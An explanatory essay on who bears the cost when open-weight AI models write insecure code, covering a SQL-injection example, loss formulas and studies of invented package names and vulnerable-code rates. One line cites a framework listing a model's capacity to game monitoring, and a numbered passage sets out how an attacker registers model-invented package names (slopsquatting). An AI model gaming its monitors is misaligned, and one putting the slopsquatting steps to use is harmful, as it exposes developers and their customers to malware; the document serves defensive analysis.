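# Who pays when freely released AI models write insecure code

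## How a model's insecure code becomes someone else's loss

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers it acquires in training, and run the model on their own machines without the developer knowing. People use these models to write software, as they do closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. Some of that software has security flaws. When an attacker exploits one, the loss often falls on people who didn't choose the model and may never have heard of it. This raises the question of who should pay and who could have prevented the loss most cheaply.

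"Open-weight" is a looser standard than "open source". Most developers publish the weights but keep the training data and pipeline private, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer, produced the framework together. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count a model as open even if its licence forbids some uses, because such restrictions are hard to enforce and easy to ignore. After release, a developer can stop offering the download but cannot recall existing copies.

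Anyone with the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, quantisation stores each parameter less precisely so the model fits on cheaper hardware, pruning removes parameters, and merging combines several models into one. A copy altered in any of these ways is a *derivative*. A freelancer who downloads the model from a public site may unknowingly be running a stranger's derivative, whose coding behaviour the original developer never tested.

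A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner did not intend. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue that gives each *type* of mistake a number. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, which lets a website visitor run their own commands on the site's database.

Programs also depend on code that other people wrote. A programmer lists the packages a program needs, and an installer fetches each one by name from a *package registry*, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes list packages that do not exist, which is called package hallucination. Usually the installation fails. But *When the Vibes Are Off* (Kemper, 2025) explains that models tend to repeat the same invented names, so an attacker can register malware under one of them and wait for somebody's installer to fetch it,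 an attack called *slopsquatting*. A package list containing an invented name and a page of flawed code are both *insecure artifacts*, things a model produces for an ordinary user that expose people to attack.

### The web shop

Suppose a developer releases the weights of a coding model. A hosting company runs the model on its servers, a tool maker builds it into a coding assistant, and a freelancer uses the assistant to build a web shop for a small seller of bicycle parts. The freelancer asks for a search box, and the model writes code that pastes whatever a visitor types into a command to the shop's database. This works for a search like "brake pads". The freelancer and the owner each try a few searches, and the shop opens.

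The database, however, cannot distinguish the programmer's part of the command from the visitor's. Some months later an attacker types a fragment of database language into the search box, the database executes it, and the page lists customers' names, addresses and passwords instead of brake pads. (This flaw is CWE-89. The safe version of the code passes the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, and takes about as much typing.) The attacker sells the list, and some customers lose money to fraud.

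Quite a few parties could end up paying for this, and each could have done something beforehand.

| Party | What it could lose | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Money, time, privacy | Use a fresh password; give the shop less data |
| Shop owner | Sales, clean-up costs | Pay for a security test; store less data |
| Freelancer | Unpaid repairs, reputation | Read the code; run a scanner |
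| Tool maker | Subscribers | Scan code before showing it; check package names |
| Model host | Business | Warn about or withdraw flawed versions |
| Model developer | Reputation | Train for secure code; test and publish results |
| Registry staff | Time spent removing malware | Block names that models often invent |
| Insurers | Payouts to the shop | Demand a test before selling cover |

Registry staff are involved only if the freelancer's code also names a bad package. Who is legally required to pay depends on the licence, negligence rules and, in Europe, product legislation. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* gives a shorter list of candidates: the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the system, and the user. It adds that open models make liability harder to divide. Kapoor and colleagues likewise found no settled norm for dividing responsibility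 for safety between the developer of an open model and its users.

Customers are in the worst position because they bear much of the loss and can do almost nothing to prevent it. The shop owner can do more but has little information to act on, because a shop with the flaw looks the same as one without it. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, describe software as a lemons market, a term from the used-car trade for a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad. Buyers therefore will not pay extra for good software, and sellers have little reason to supply it. Sometimes, they add, the seller does not know either. That is probably true of the freelancer, particularly one who practises vibe coding, which Kemper describes as accepting a model's code without thorough review or manual testing.

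In the web shop case, only the attacker meant harm, and the attacker did not need an AI model. The case therefore differs from *misuse*, where someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for example to find the hole in the search box. Kapoor and colleagues built their risk framework for misuse only. Tse and colleagues also cover accidents, and their entry on the "propagation of flaws" comes close to this case. It describes many applications relying on a few open models, so that a defect in one model appears in all the applications built on it. Their examples are embedded biases, adversarial vulnerabilities and a capacity to game monitoring. A tendency to write injectable search boxes seems to fit the same description.

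### Why the loss tends to stay where it falls

An *externality* is a cost that a decision imposes on someone who had no part in making it. Here, a *security externality* is a security loss that falls on someone who chose neither to release the model nor to use it. The customers' losses qualify, and so do the shop owner's, because the freelancer chose the model. If the owner had prompted the model herself, her lost sales would not be an externality, but the customers' losses still would be. Jean Camp and Catherine Wolfram compared vulnerabilities to pollution and proposed a market in vulnerability credits. Cybersecurity Wiki's *Pricing Security* summarizes their paper.

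The best-known evidence that this matters comes from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Anderson reported in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks suffered much less fraud despite spending less on security. The technology was much the same on both sides of the Atlantic. Anderson concluded that problems should be expected wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails. This evidence compares a few countries and is not a controlled experiment, but the web shop has the same structure, with more parties involved.

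In the economics of accidents, the standard starting point for deciding who should bear a loss is the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Calabresi held that the main purpose of accident law is to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, so he looked for the "cheapest cost avoider". *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) restated the rule as putting the cost on the party that "can most cheaply avoid" it. Efficiency requires such a rule here because, in practice, the customers don't know which model wrote the search box. If everyone knew everything and could bargain freely, the rule would hardly be needed, since the customers could pay the developer for a model that writes safer search boxes.

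It is unclear who the cheapest avoider is here. The freelancer could fix the flaw by changing a line, but only after spotting it. The tool maker could write one scanner that catches the same mistake for every user. The developer could lower the flaw rate for everyone downstream, at a cost that outsiders do not know. When the cheapest avoider is uncertain, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever can most easily induce that party to act. Anderson gives an example that he credits to the economist Hal Varian. People who would happily spend 100 dollars on antivirus software to protect themselves would not spend one dollar to stop their machines being used to attack Amazon. Varian proposed charging the network operators, who could press their customers to install the software or bundle it with the subscription.

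In the web shop example, the tool maker and the host resemble the network operators because they deal directly with the freelancer and choose which models to offer. But with open weights, the freelancer can download the model and run it on a laptop, and then there may be no tool maker or host to charge.

Insurers are another possible middleman. Anderson and Moore note that insurers can send assessors, spread good practice and, over time, gather the data to price risks properly, but that cyber-insurance has trouble with losses that occur together. A popular model that writes the same vulnerability into thousands of shops' code would produce such losses.

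Besides efficiency, Calabresi and Melamed discuss the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice as reasons for deciding who should bear a loss. Someone might therefore want to spare the customers regardless of who could act most cheaply. Who the cheapest avoider is also remains a question of fact. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, judged the cheapest-avoider idea a useful and justifiably influential simplification, but complained that Calabresi had condemned negligence law without investigating how it actually worked.

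### Counting the loss

A simple model helps to keep the facts in order. Let *N* be the number of times people use a model for some job, *f* the flaw rate (the share of uses that produce a flaw), *s* the chance that the flaw survives review, *e* the chance that someone then exploits it, and *H* the loss if they do. The expected loss is

$$L = N \times f \times s \times e \times H$$

To judge a release, though, one needs to know what people would have done without it. They might have used a closed model, an older open one or a human programmer, or they might not have built the shop at all. *Marginal harm* subtracts the same product for that alternative, marked here with zeros:

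$$M = N f s e H - N_0 f_0 s_0 e_0 H_0$$

Kapoor and colleagues made this kind of comparison central to the debate about misuse. The subtraction works just as well for honest use.

The following numbers are invented. If no open-weight model is released, people build 100,000 web shops a year with a closed model. One in five, or 20,000, has a flaw. Half of those flaws survive review, so 10,000 shops open with one. Attackers break into 2% of these, or 200, and each break-in costs 50,000 dollars, for an expected loss of 10 million dollars. If a developer releases an open-weight model, everyone switches to it. The table varies only the number of shops and the flaw rate.

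| Case | Shops | Flaw rate | Break-ins | Loss (million dollars) | Marginal harm (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 100,000 | 20% | 200 | 10 | n/a |
| Worse code, same use | 100,000 | 25% | 250 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Equal code, more use | 150,000 | 20% | 300 | 15 | 5 |
| Better code, more use | 150,000 | 15% | 225 | 11.25 | 1.25 |

The third case has twice the marginal harm of the second, even though the new model's code is no worse than the old one's. In the last case the code is clearly better, but the total loss still rises. With 150,000 shops, the flaw rate would have to drop to about 13.3% to break even. This assumes that the newcomers review their code as well as everyone else does. If 80% of the flaws in the extra 50,000 shops survived review, those shops would add 8 million dollars to the total loss rather than 5 million.

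Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, made the same point about driving. More driving means more accidents even if every driver takes proper care, and drivers who do not pay for those accidents will drive too much. At a 20% flaw rate and ordinary review, each extra shop carries an expected loss of 100 dollars, but most are presumably worth far more than that to somebody. The excess consists of shops worth less than 100 dollars, say 40, which go ahead only because other people bear the loss.

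The formula leaves out the cost of precautions. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, includes it by defining total cost as the level of activity times the sum of the cost of care and the expected harm. Including it reveals a weakness in the search for a single cheapest avoider. In the third case, the loss is 15 million dollars. If a 30-dollar review of each shop halves the share of flaws that survive, the freelancers spend 4.5 million, the loss falls to 7.5 million, and the total is 12 million. If the developer instead spends 1 million on training that cuts the flaw rate to 15%, the total is 12.25 million, slightly more than with review. But if both act, the total is about 11.1 million, lower than if either acts alone. Shavell explains that the idea of a least-cost avoider assumes one party's care is enough to prevent the accident, whereas review and training each remove only some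 of the flaws.

Multiplying averages also hides the fact that the chance of exploitation probably rises with the number of shops that share a flaw, because an attacker who has learned to exploit one shop's search box can try the same attack on the others.

### Open is not the same as weaker

A *weaker* model is less capable than the best available at the time because it is smaller, older or altered. Openness concerns who can get the weights. An open model need not be weaker, although people often talk as if the two go together. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for open models that approach or match the frontier, and they allow for releases that exceed the best closed ones. Closed developers also sell *compact models*, which are smaller or cheaper versions of their flagships, and a freelancer on a budget may well use one.

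If weaker models do write more flaws, which should be measured rather than assumed, a model's weakness mainly affects *f*. Openness can raise *N* by making the model cheap or letting it run where a closed service cannot. It also affects how long a bad *f* lasts. The host of a closed model can replace it for every user at once, but Tse and colleagues note that a corrected version of an open model works only if people downstream choose to adopt it. A freelancer who downloaded the old weights in March can keep using them to produce the same flawed search box.

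## Invented package names in 2024 and 2026

Invented package names are the easiest flaw to count in model-written code, because a registry either lists a name or does not. The counts also help to separate the effect of a model being open from the effect of it being weak. In 2024, open models invented names about four times as often as closed ones. By 2026, one large open model's rate was within the range of competing closed models, while small open models still invented many names, at least on some kinds of question.

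Suppose the freelancer from the web shop example asks a model for code that prints parcel labels. A slopsquatting attack would run as follows.

1. An attacker puts thousands of ordinary programming questions to the same model, or a related one, and notes every package name in the answers that the registry does not list.
2. The attacker registers one of these names and uploads malware under it. This takes only an email address, and according to Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads.
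3. The freelancer asks for the label code, and the model's answer includes a command to install the package of that name.
4. The freelancer runs the command. The installer finds the name in the registry and downloads the attacker's package, whose code can then run with the freelancer's access to the shop.

The attacker needs the model to produce the same wrong name again for somebody else, but never has to contact the freelancer or tamper with the model. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word "slopsquatting" in April 2025. The word combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspellings of popular packages.

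### Sixteen models in 2024

The baseline for this subject is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. It tested 16 models on Python and JavaScript prompts. Half the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and half were tasks that a Llama 2 model wrote from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples.

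Import statements don't reliably show which packages a piece of code needs, because a package can have a different name from the module it supplies. For example, Python code that imports `cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected package names in three ways. They took names from explicit install commands, which appeared in 7% of outputs. They showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code required. They also repeated the original task and asked which packages would help with it. They then compared all the names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024.

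The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were not on the lists, including 205,474 different names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. The table shows the share of names that did not exist.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Python (%) | JavaScript (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | undisclosed | 3.59 | 4.00 |
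| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 4.05 | 5.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | 5.76 | 8.65 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 1.3 | 13.63 | 27.45 |
| WizardCoder | 33 | 14.31 | 14.93 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 33 | 16.53 | 17.12 |
| Magicoder | 6.7 | 16.60 | 29.85 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 6.7 | 16.61 | 24.06 |
| Mixtral | 8 × 7 | 16.79 | 21.22 |
| CodeLlama | 13 | 18.03 | 28.62 |
| OpenChat | 7 | 18.31 | 23.04 |
| WizardCoder-Python | 7 | 20.69 | n/a |
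| Mistral | 7 | 20.71 | 24.79 |
| CodeLlama-Python | 34 | 20.97 | n/a |
| CodeLlama | 34 | 21.15 | 34.57 |
| CodeLlama | 7 | 26.12 | 35.71 |

The three commercial models all came from OpenAI. Eight of the 13 open models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and Spracklen and colleagues ran all the open models in quantised (compressed) form, as a user with modest hardware would. They expected the compression to make little difference. But the study compared small, compressed open models with the leading closed models of the time, so it cannot show that openness caused the gap. Size does not fully explain the results either. The smallest DeepSeek model had the lowest Python rate of any open model, but the highest JavaScript rate of the three DeepSeek models.

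An attacker cares more about whether a model repeats an invented name than about how often it invents names. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find names that recur by running a prompt twice. But 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one of the 16 models, so in 2024 an attacker mostly had to study the model that the victims used.

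Spracklen and colleagues also tried to stop two of the models from inventing package names. For retrieval, a program looked up real packages relevant to the task and added them to the prompt. For self-refinement, the model judged whether the names it gave were valid and tried again if not. For fine-tuning, they trained the models on the earlier answers, leaving out those with invented names. The first five columns of figures below give rates of invented names, and the last two give scores on HumanEval, a test of whether code works. All figures are percentages.

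| Model | No fix | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Fine-tuning | All three | Working code before fine-tuning | Working code after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.14 | 12.24 | 13.04 | 2.66 | 2.40 | 51.4 | 25.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28 | 13.40 | 25.51 | 10.27 | 9.32 | 19.6 | 16.4 |

Fine-tuning brought the DeepSeek model's rate of invented package names below that of every GPT model in the study, but the share of test problems it solved fell by half. Few users would accept that trade. However, this was one academic team's first attempt, and a developer who mixed package examples into the original training might well lose less performance.

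### Five models in 2026

In April 2026 Churilov, an independent researcher, gave five newer models the same prompts and collected 199,840 answers. One of the five, DeepSeek V3.2, has open weights and is far larger than any open model in the 2024 study. The figures below come from the paper's fourth version, from November 2026. A "mention" is one package reference in an answer.

| Model | Weights | Invented, all mentions (%) | Python (%) | JavaScript (%) | Answers with an invented name (%) | No usable code (%) |
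|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | open | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | closed | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

Invented names made up 4.80% of DeepSeek V3.2's package mentions, which is within the range of the commercial models. Its differences from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini could be due to chance, but both Claude models did better. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate and GPT-5.4-mini the highest, though both are compact models. GPT-5.4-mini moves from worst to best if the rate is calculated per answer instead of per mention, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Churilov ran it at its minimal reasoning setting to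 save money.

Churilov concludes that these models are level with the best commercial models of 2024, whose rates ran from 3.59% to an average of 5.2%. That is roughly right, but 3.59% is GPT-4 Turbo's rate for Python alone. All five newer models have higher rates than GPT-4 Turbo in Python and lower rates than its 4.00% in JavaScript. Churilov also took package names from install commands and import statements in the models' answers, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models for lists. Churilov did not retest any of the 2024 open models with the new procedure, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 21.7% to 4.80% reflects a better model. The comparison between DeepSeek V3.2 and its closed rivals doesn't have this problem, because all five went through the same procedure.

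Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, from 4.62% to 6.10%, for two main reasons. They used package lists from 2025, so they counted a real package as invented if it appeared after the lists were made but before the answers were generated. They also counted import names such as `cv2` as package names. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections cut the number of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were names of packages that already existed, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name.

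For the fourth version, Churilov looked up each remaining name in the live registry by two methods and repeated this at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four lookups agreed. If a package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with the date of the answer, so a name that someone registered afterwards still counted as invented. However, an invented name that an attacker had registered before April 2026 would count as a real package.

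The result for open models comes from one model tested by one author. Churilov reached DeepSeek V3.2 through the developer's own service, and some response data from the same period listed a different model, `deepseek-v4-flash`, so it is not certain which one produced the answers. The prompts have been public since January 2025 and may have entered the newer models' training data, which would lower their rates. Churilov did not test small, fine-tuned or compressed open models, which are the kind a freelancer can run on a laptop, and warns that they may still show rates like those of 2024.

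### Shared names and registered names

All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 of them for PyPI and 16 for npm. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of four companies' models at once. Churilov suggests the models may have learned from the same tutorials, which call a package by an informal name, or may extend the same naming conventions too far. Just over half of the shared names (54) are one character away from a real package's name.

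The 104 shared names make up about 5% of the 2,282 different names that the five models invented, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. Blocking them would therefore remove a large part of the problem for all five models. Some are already closed to outsiders. Four of the npm names, for example, belong to a reserved group that only the organisation behind the Ember framework can add to. PyPI's security staff reported that, of the names on an earlier, longer version of the list, their existing rules left only 41 open to registration.

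Churilov checked the registries for the 2,282 invented names to see whether anyone was exploiting them. By 7 November 2026, after about six months, people had registered 25 of the names (1.1%). One of the packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, including one whose publisher described it as a reservation. Churilov did not open the other 22, so the study does not show whether attackers, defenders or ordinary programmers registered them.

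The loss formula combines a model's flaw rate with the chance of exploitation, and these figures give a rough idea of the result. In 10,000 package mentions, DeepSeek V3.2 would invent about 480. If somebody registers the names in 1.1% of those invented mentions within six months, about five mentions would lead to a live package, harmful or not. At the 2024 average invention rate for open models, about 24 would.

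Churilov had also accidentally made the list of shared names public on 30 April, which created an unplanned test of whether publicity attracts registrations. People registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in each group. However, the published group is small, and the main comparison could only have detected a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware. Thirteen were npm names, which npm now holds with harmless placeholders, and the other ten were PyPI names whose packages are gone. These packages once existed, so their names are not invented in quite the same sense, but a model with fixed weights will keep suggesting them long after registry staff have removed the malware.

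### Small open models

Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on small models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. They tested eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 tasks in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust, and compared the answers with registry lists from March 2026. They added modules that come with a language, such as Python's `math`, because registries don't list them. Without this correction, the average rate of invented names in Python would have been 32.3% instead of 24.7%. They think earlier studies left these modules out. Even the largest overestimate they found for Python, 9.4 percentage points, would not close the 2024 gap of about 14 points between open and commercial models in that language.

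| Model | Parameters (billions) | Invented, all names (%) | Invented, average per task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 47.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 27.6 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 1.3 | 39.2 | 21.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 6.7 | 20.9 | 20.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 38.2 | 24.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 18.4 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| Mistral | 7 | 16.1 | 13.5 |

Across all names combined, the larger model in each family invents roughly half as many as the smaller one. The per-task average falls much less, because the smallest models sometimes give long lists full of invented names, and these dominate the combined count. The per-task average has a different bias. It counts a task as zero when the model names no package, which makes the smallest DeepSeek model look better than it is. By either measure, all eight models have rates well above those of Churilov's five.

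That comparison is not like for like either. Djire and colleagues told the models to reply with only a list of packages, which makes it hard for a model to answer that a task needs none. They also used a fairly random sampling setting. When they made each model always pick its most probable next word, the average rate fell from 29.7% to 25.6%. Retrieval brought it down to 18.1%, although it made JavaScript answers worse for seven of the eight models. The models are also old as well as small. The newest, Gemma 3, is from 2025.

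The choice of task can matter more than any of this. Hillah and colleagues gave six models 189 ordinary Python tasks from a public benchmark called BigCodeBench, most of which involve well-known libraries. After matching import names to package names, they found no invented packages in the 1,134 resulting programs. The six models included CodeLlama 7B, run locally, which had the highest rate in the 2024 study, 26%. With no invented packages in 189 programs, its true rate on such tasks is probably below about 1.6% of programs, which is still far below its 2024 rate.

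Hillah and colleagues then wrote 100 prompts that asked for obscure or made-up libraries by name. From their published rates, one can work out how many of each model's 100 programs imported a package that did not exist:

| Model | Programs with a non-existent package, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36 |
| Codestral 22B | 42 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 45 |
| Mistral Large | 46 |
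| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51 |

On these prompts, the small local models did no worse than much larger ones. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) found only a modest benefit from size in a similar test of 17 models. The models treated nonexistent npm packages as real on 94% of prompts, compared with 87% for those with at least 80 billion parameters. For PyPI, the figures were 63% and 50%. Copying a false name from the user is a different failure from inventing one, though, and an attacker could exploit it only if the user already had the false name in mind.

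Raj and Sahu (2026) also tested local models in *Names Can Hurt*. They built a detector for suspicious packages and tried it on Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.3 70B as a backup, using 300 prompts, 105 of which were adversarial. Only about 11% of the package names were missing from PyPI. The detector flagged 21.7%, which happens to equal the 2024 average for open models, but half of the flagged names exist on PyPI. The detector flagged those because of their metadata, and Raj and Sahu had not checked whether they were lookalikes or small legitimate projects. On data-engineering tasks, the small model never failed in both of its attempts to give an answer without flagged packages, but on the hardest group of adversarial prompts it did so 73% of the time.

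A freelancer who uses a small open model for routine work with popular libraries may rarely see an invented package name. The risk grows when a task needs an unusual library, which is also when the freelancer is least likely to recognise a wrong name.

### Two names that spread

On 14 January 2026, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered an npm package called `react-codeshift`. No package by that name had existed before, but 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to install it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces the name to "skill" files, which contain instructions for coding agents. According to Aikido, a model had apparently combined the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, and the result first appeared in a batch of 47 model-written skills. People then copied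 the files, adapted them and translated them into Japanese without checking the name. Eriksen's package was empty, but it began to receive downloads, some from agents following the instructions.

Aikido also describes an earlier test by another researcher, Bar Lanyado, who uploaded a harmless package under the invented name `huggingface-cli`. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, and the install command appeared in the instructions for a project by Alibaba, the Chinese technology company.

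Neither case hurt anyone, because a researcher registered the name first. But both show that people who never used the model that invented the name, or any model, run the same risk if they follow copied instructions that include it.

### Who pays, and what a check costs

If an attack succeeds, whoever installed the package is harmed first, because the attacker's code can read the passwords and keys on that machine. If those include the keys to the web shop, the attacker can also steal the customers' data, just as they could through the flawed search box.

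Registry staff have extra work even when no attack succeeds, and the models' developers don't pay them for it. They remove malware, reserve names that attackers could register, and respond to researchers. PyPI's security team reviewed Churilov's list, and Socket, a security company, reviewed the npm names on it.

Checking whether a package exists takes very little time. Churilov made 14,821 lookups in two sessions of under an hour and a half each, sending no more than one request a second to each server, and met no errors. A coding assistant could check every name before showing it to the user. Checking at the moment of installation adds little protection, because a missing package would fail to install anyway. A simple existence check also passes any invented name that an attacker has registered, which is why Spracklen and colleagues dismiss it as a defence. The check is more useful earlier.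 Had someone checked `react-codeshift` when the model first wrote it, the name would probably not have reached 237 repositories, which an attacker could then have targeted by registering it.

A tool has to check a package's history to catch names that attackers have already taken. Hillah and colleagues flag packages that are less than 180 days old and lack details such as an author. Their method found two, and both may be legitimate, so they treat a flag as a reason to investigate a package, not to block it. An attacker can fill in the missing details, but the date a package first appeared is harder to fake. A model from 2024 cannot have learned about a package that first appeared in 2026, so a warning seems reasonable if the model suggests one without a web search or a hint from the user. This test suits open models because their weights do not change after release.

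A freelancer who runs a bare model on a laptop may have no tool that makes these checks. Protection then depends on the model's developer, who can find the invented names, and the registries, which can refuse them. Churilov spent about $11 on the 39,969 answers from DeepSeek V3.2 and about $1,160 on the whole five-model run. A developer could do the same before a release and give the registries the resulting list, without the loss of code quality that came with fine-tuning. However, an attacker can get the same list for the same price, and the developer's list might miss names that a derivative invents, since altering the weights can change which names a model produces.

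## Vulnerable code from seven model families

Researchers can't look up whether a program is secure the way they can look up a package name in a registry. To find out how often models write insecure code like the web shop's search box, they give the models programming tasks in which a flaw is likely and check the answers for it. The results depend on the tasks, how the researchers look for flaws and which models they choose, and research teams have reached opposite conclusions about open-weight models.

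*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models from seven families. Twelve are closed models from Google and OpenAI. The other 20 have open weights and come from five Chinese developers: Alibaba (which makes Qwen), DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. The team tested three successive releases from each family and, where the developer offered one, a compact model alongside the flagship. Each model answered 119 tasks 100 times, which produced 380,800 programs. Among the newest flagships, the model that wrote working but insecure code most often and the one that did so least often were both closed.

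### One program, two tests

The tasks come from *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers 31 CWE types in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task is to write a single function, given its name and inputs, a description of what it should do and the libraries it may use. The description never mentions security, but every task carries a security risk. For example, one function handles a user-supplied web address that the site will then redirect to, so careless code could send people to an attacker's site.

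The benchmark puts each program through two tests.

1. The functional test runs the program on ordinary inputs and compares the results with the expected ones.
2. The security test runs the same program on an input designed to exploit the flaw and observes what happens. For SQL injection, it checks whether the attack has tampered with the data. For code that an attacker could keep busy indefinitely, it sets a time limit. For some C programs, it uses a tool that reports reads outside the permitted memory.

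For each task, Peng and colleagues wrote a sample answer that passes both tests and at least one that works but fails the security test. The samples show that a safe solution exists and that the flaw doesn't stop the program from working, so a freelancer who only tries the program will not notice the flaw. Without the functional test, a function that does nothing would count as secure because it has no injection flaw. A program that passes both tests may still have flaws that its security test doesn't check for.

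### Measuring the gap

For task *i*, suppose that $p_i$ of the *n* = 100 answers pass the functional test and $b_i$ pass both tests. Peng and colleagues' two scores are averages over the *T* = 119 tasks:

$$\text{func@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-p_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right] \qquad \text{func-sec@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-b_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

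The fraction is the chance that *k* answers drawn at random from the 100 include no success. So func@*k* estimates how often at least one of *k* attempts works, and func-sec@*k* how often at least one works and is also secure. Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, added two measures. The functionality-security gap is the first score minus the second:

$$\Delta(k) = \text{func@}k - \text{func-sec@}k$$

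The conditional vulnerability rate (CVR) is the share of working code that is insecure. If *p* answers work across a group of tasks, such as all those in one language, and *b* of them are also secure, then

$$\text{CVR} = 1 - \frac{b}{p}$$

Suppose 90 of a model's 100 answers to a task work, and 10 of those are also secure. For a single attempt, func@1 is 0.9, func-sec@1 is 0.1 and the gap is 0.8. With 50 attempts, the chance of getting at least one secure answer is about 99.9%, and the gap almost disappears. The score for 50 attempts shows whether a model can produce a secure answer at all. The score for one attempt is closer to the freelancer's experience, because someone who cannot recognise the secure answer gains little from having it among 50.

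On single attempts, 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs worked and its gap was 0.28, so about 66% both worked and passed the security test. About 30% of its working programs were therefore insecure (0.28 divided by 0.94). GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was 0.13. If its code worked as often as Gemini's, about 14% of its working programs were insecure, roughly half Gemini's share.

A comparison with an older Google model shows that the gap can hide progress. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published gap, the published change in that gap, and the share of code that worked.

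| Single attempts | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 69% | 94% |
| Works and passes the security test | about 38% | about 66% |
| Works but is insecure (the gap) | about 31% | 28% |
| Insecure share of working code | about 45% | about 30% |

The gap barely moved because the newer model writes more working code, both with and without flaws. But a freelancer throws away code that doesn't work, so the last row is closer to the flaw rate *f* in the loss formula, and it fell by about a third. Peng and colleagues chose tasks where flaws are likely, so none of these figures is the flaw rate for programming in general.

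### Three releases from each family

The next table shows, in percentage points, how much the gap changed between each family's first flagship and its newest. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Family | Weights | Change, one attempt | Change, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | closed | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| Google | closed | −2.7 (not significant) | −10.7 |
| DeepSeek | open | −9.4 | −16.0 |
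| MiniMax | open | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen | open | −5.0 | −3.3 (not significant) |
| Z.ai | open | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | open | −3.7 | not significant |

Every family improved significantly in at least one column, but none closed the gap. Santos de Moura and colleagues called a change significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. With 14 comparisons, one or two might pass that threshold by luck. Dividing the threshold by 14, a common correction, leaves clear improvements for OpenAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax but not for Google, Qwen or Moonshot. This split does not match the one between open and closed families.

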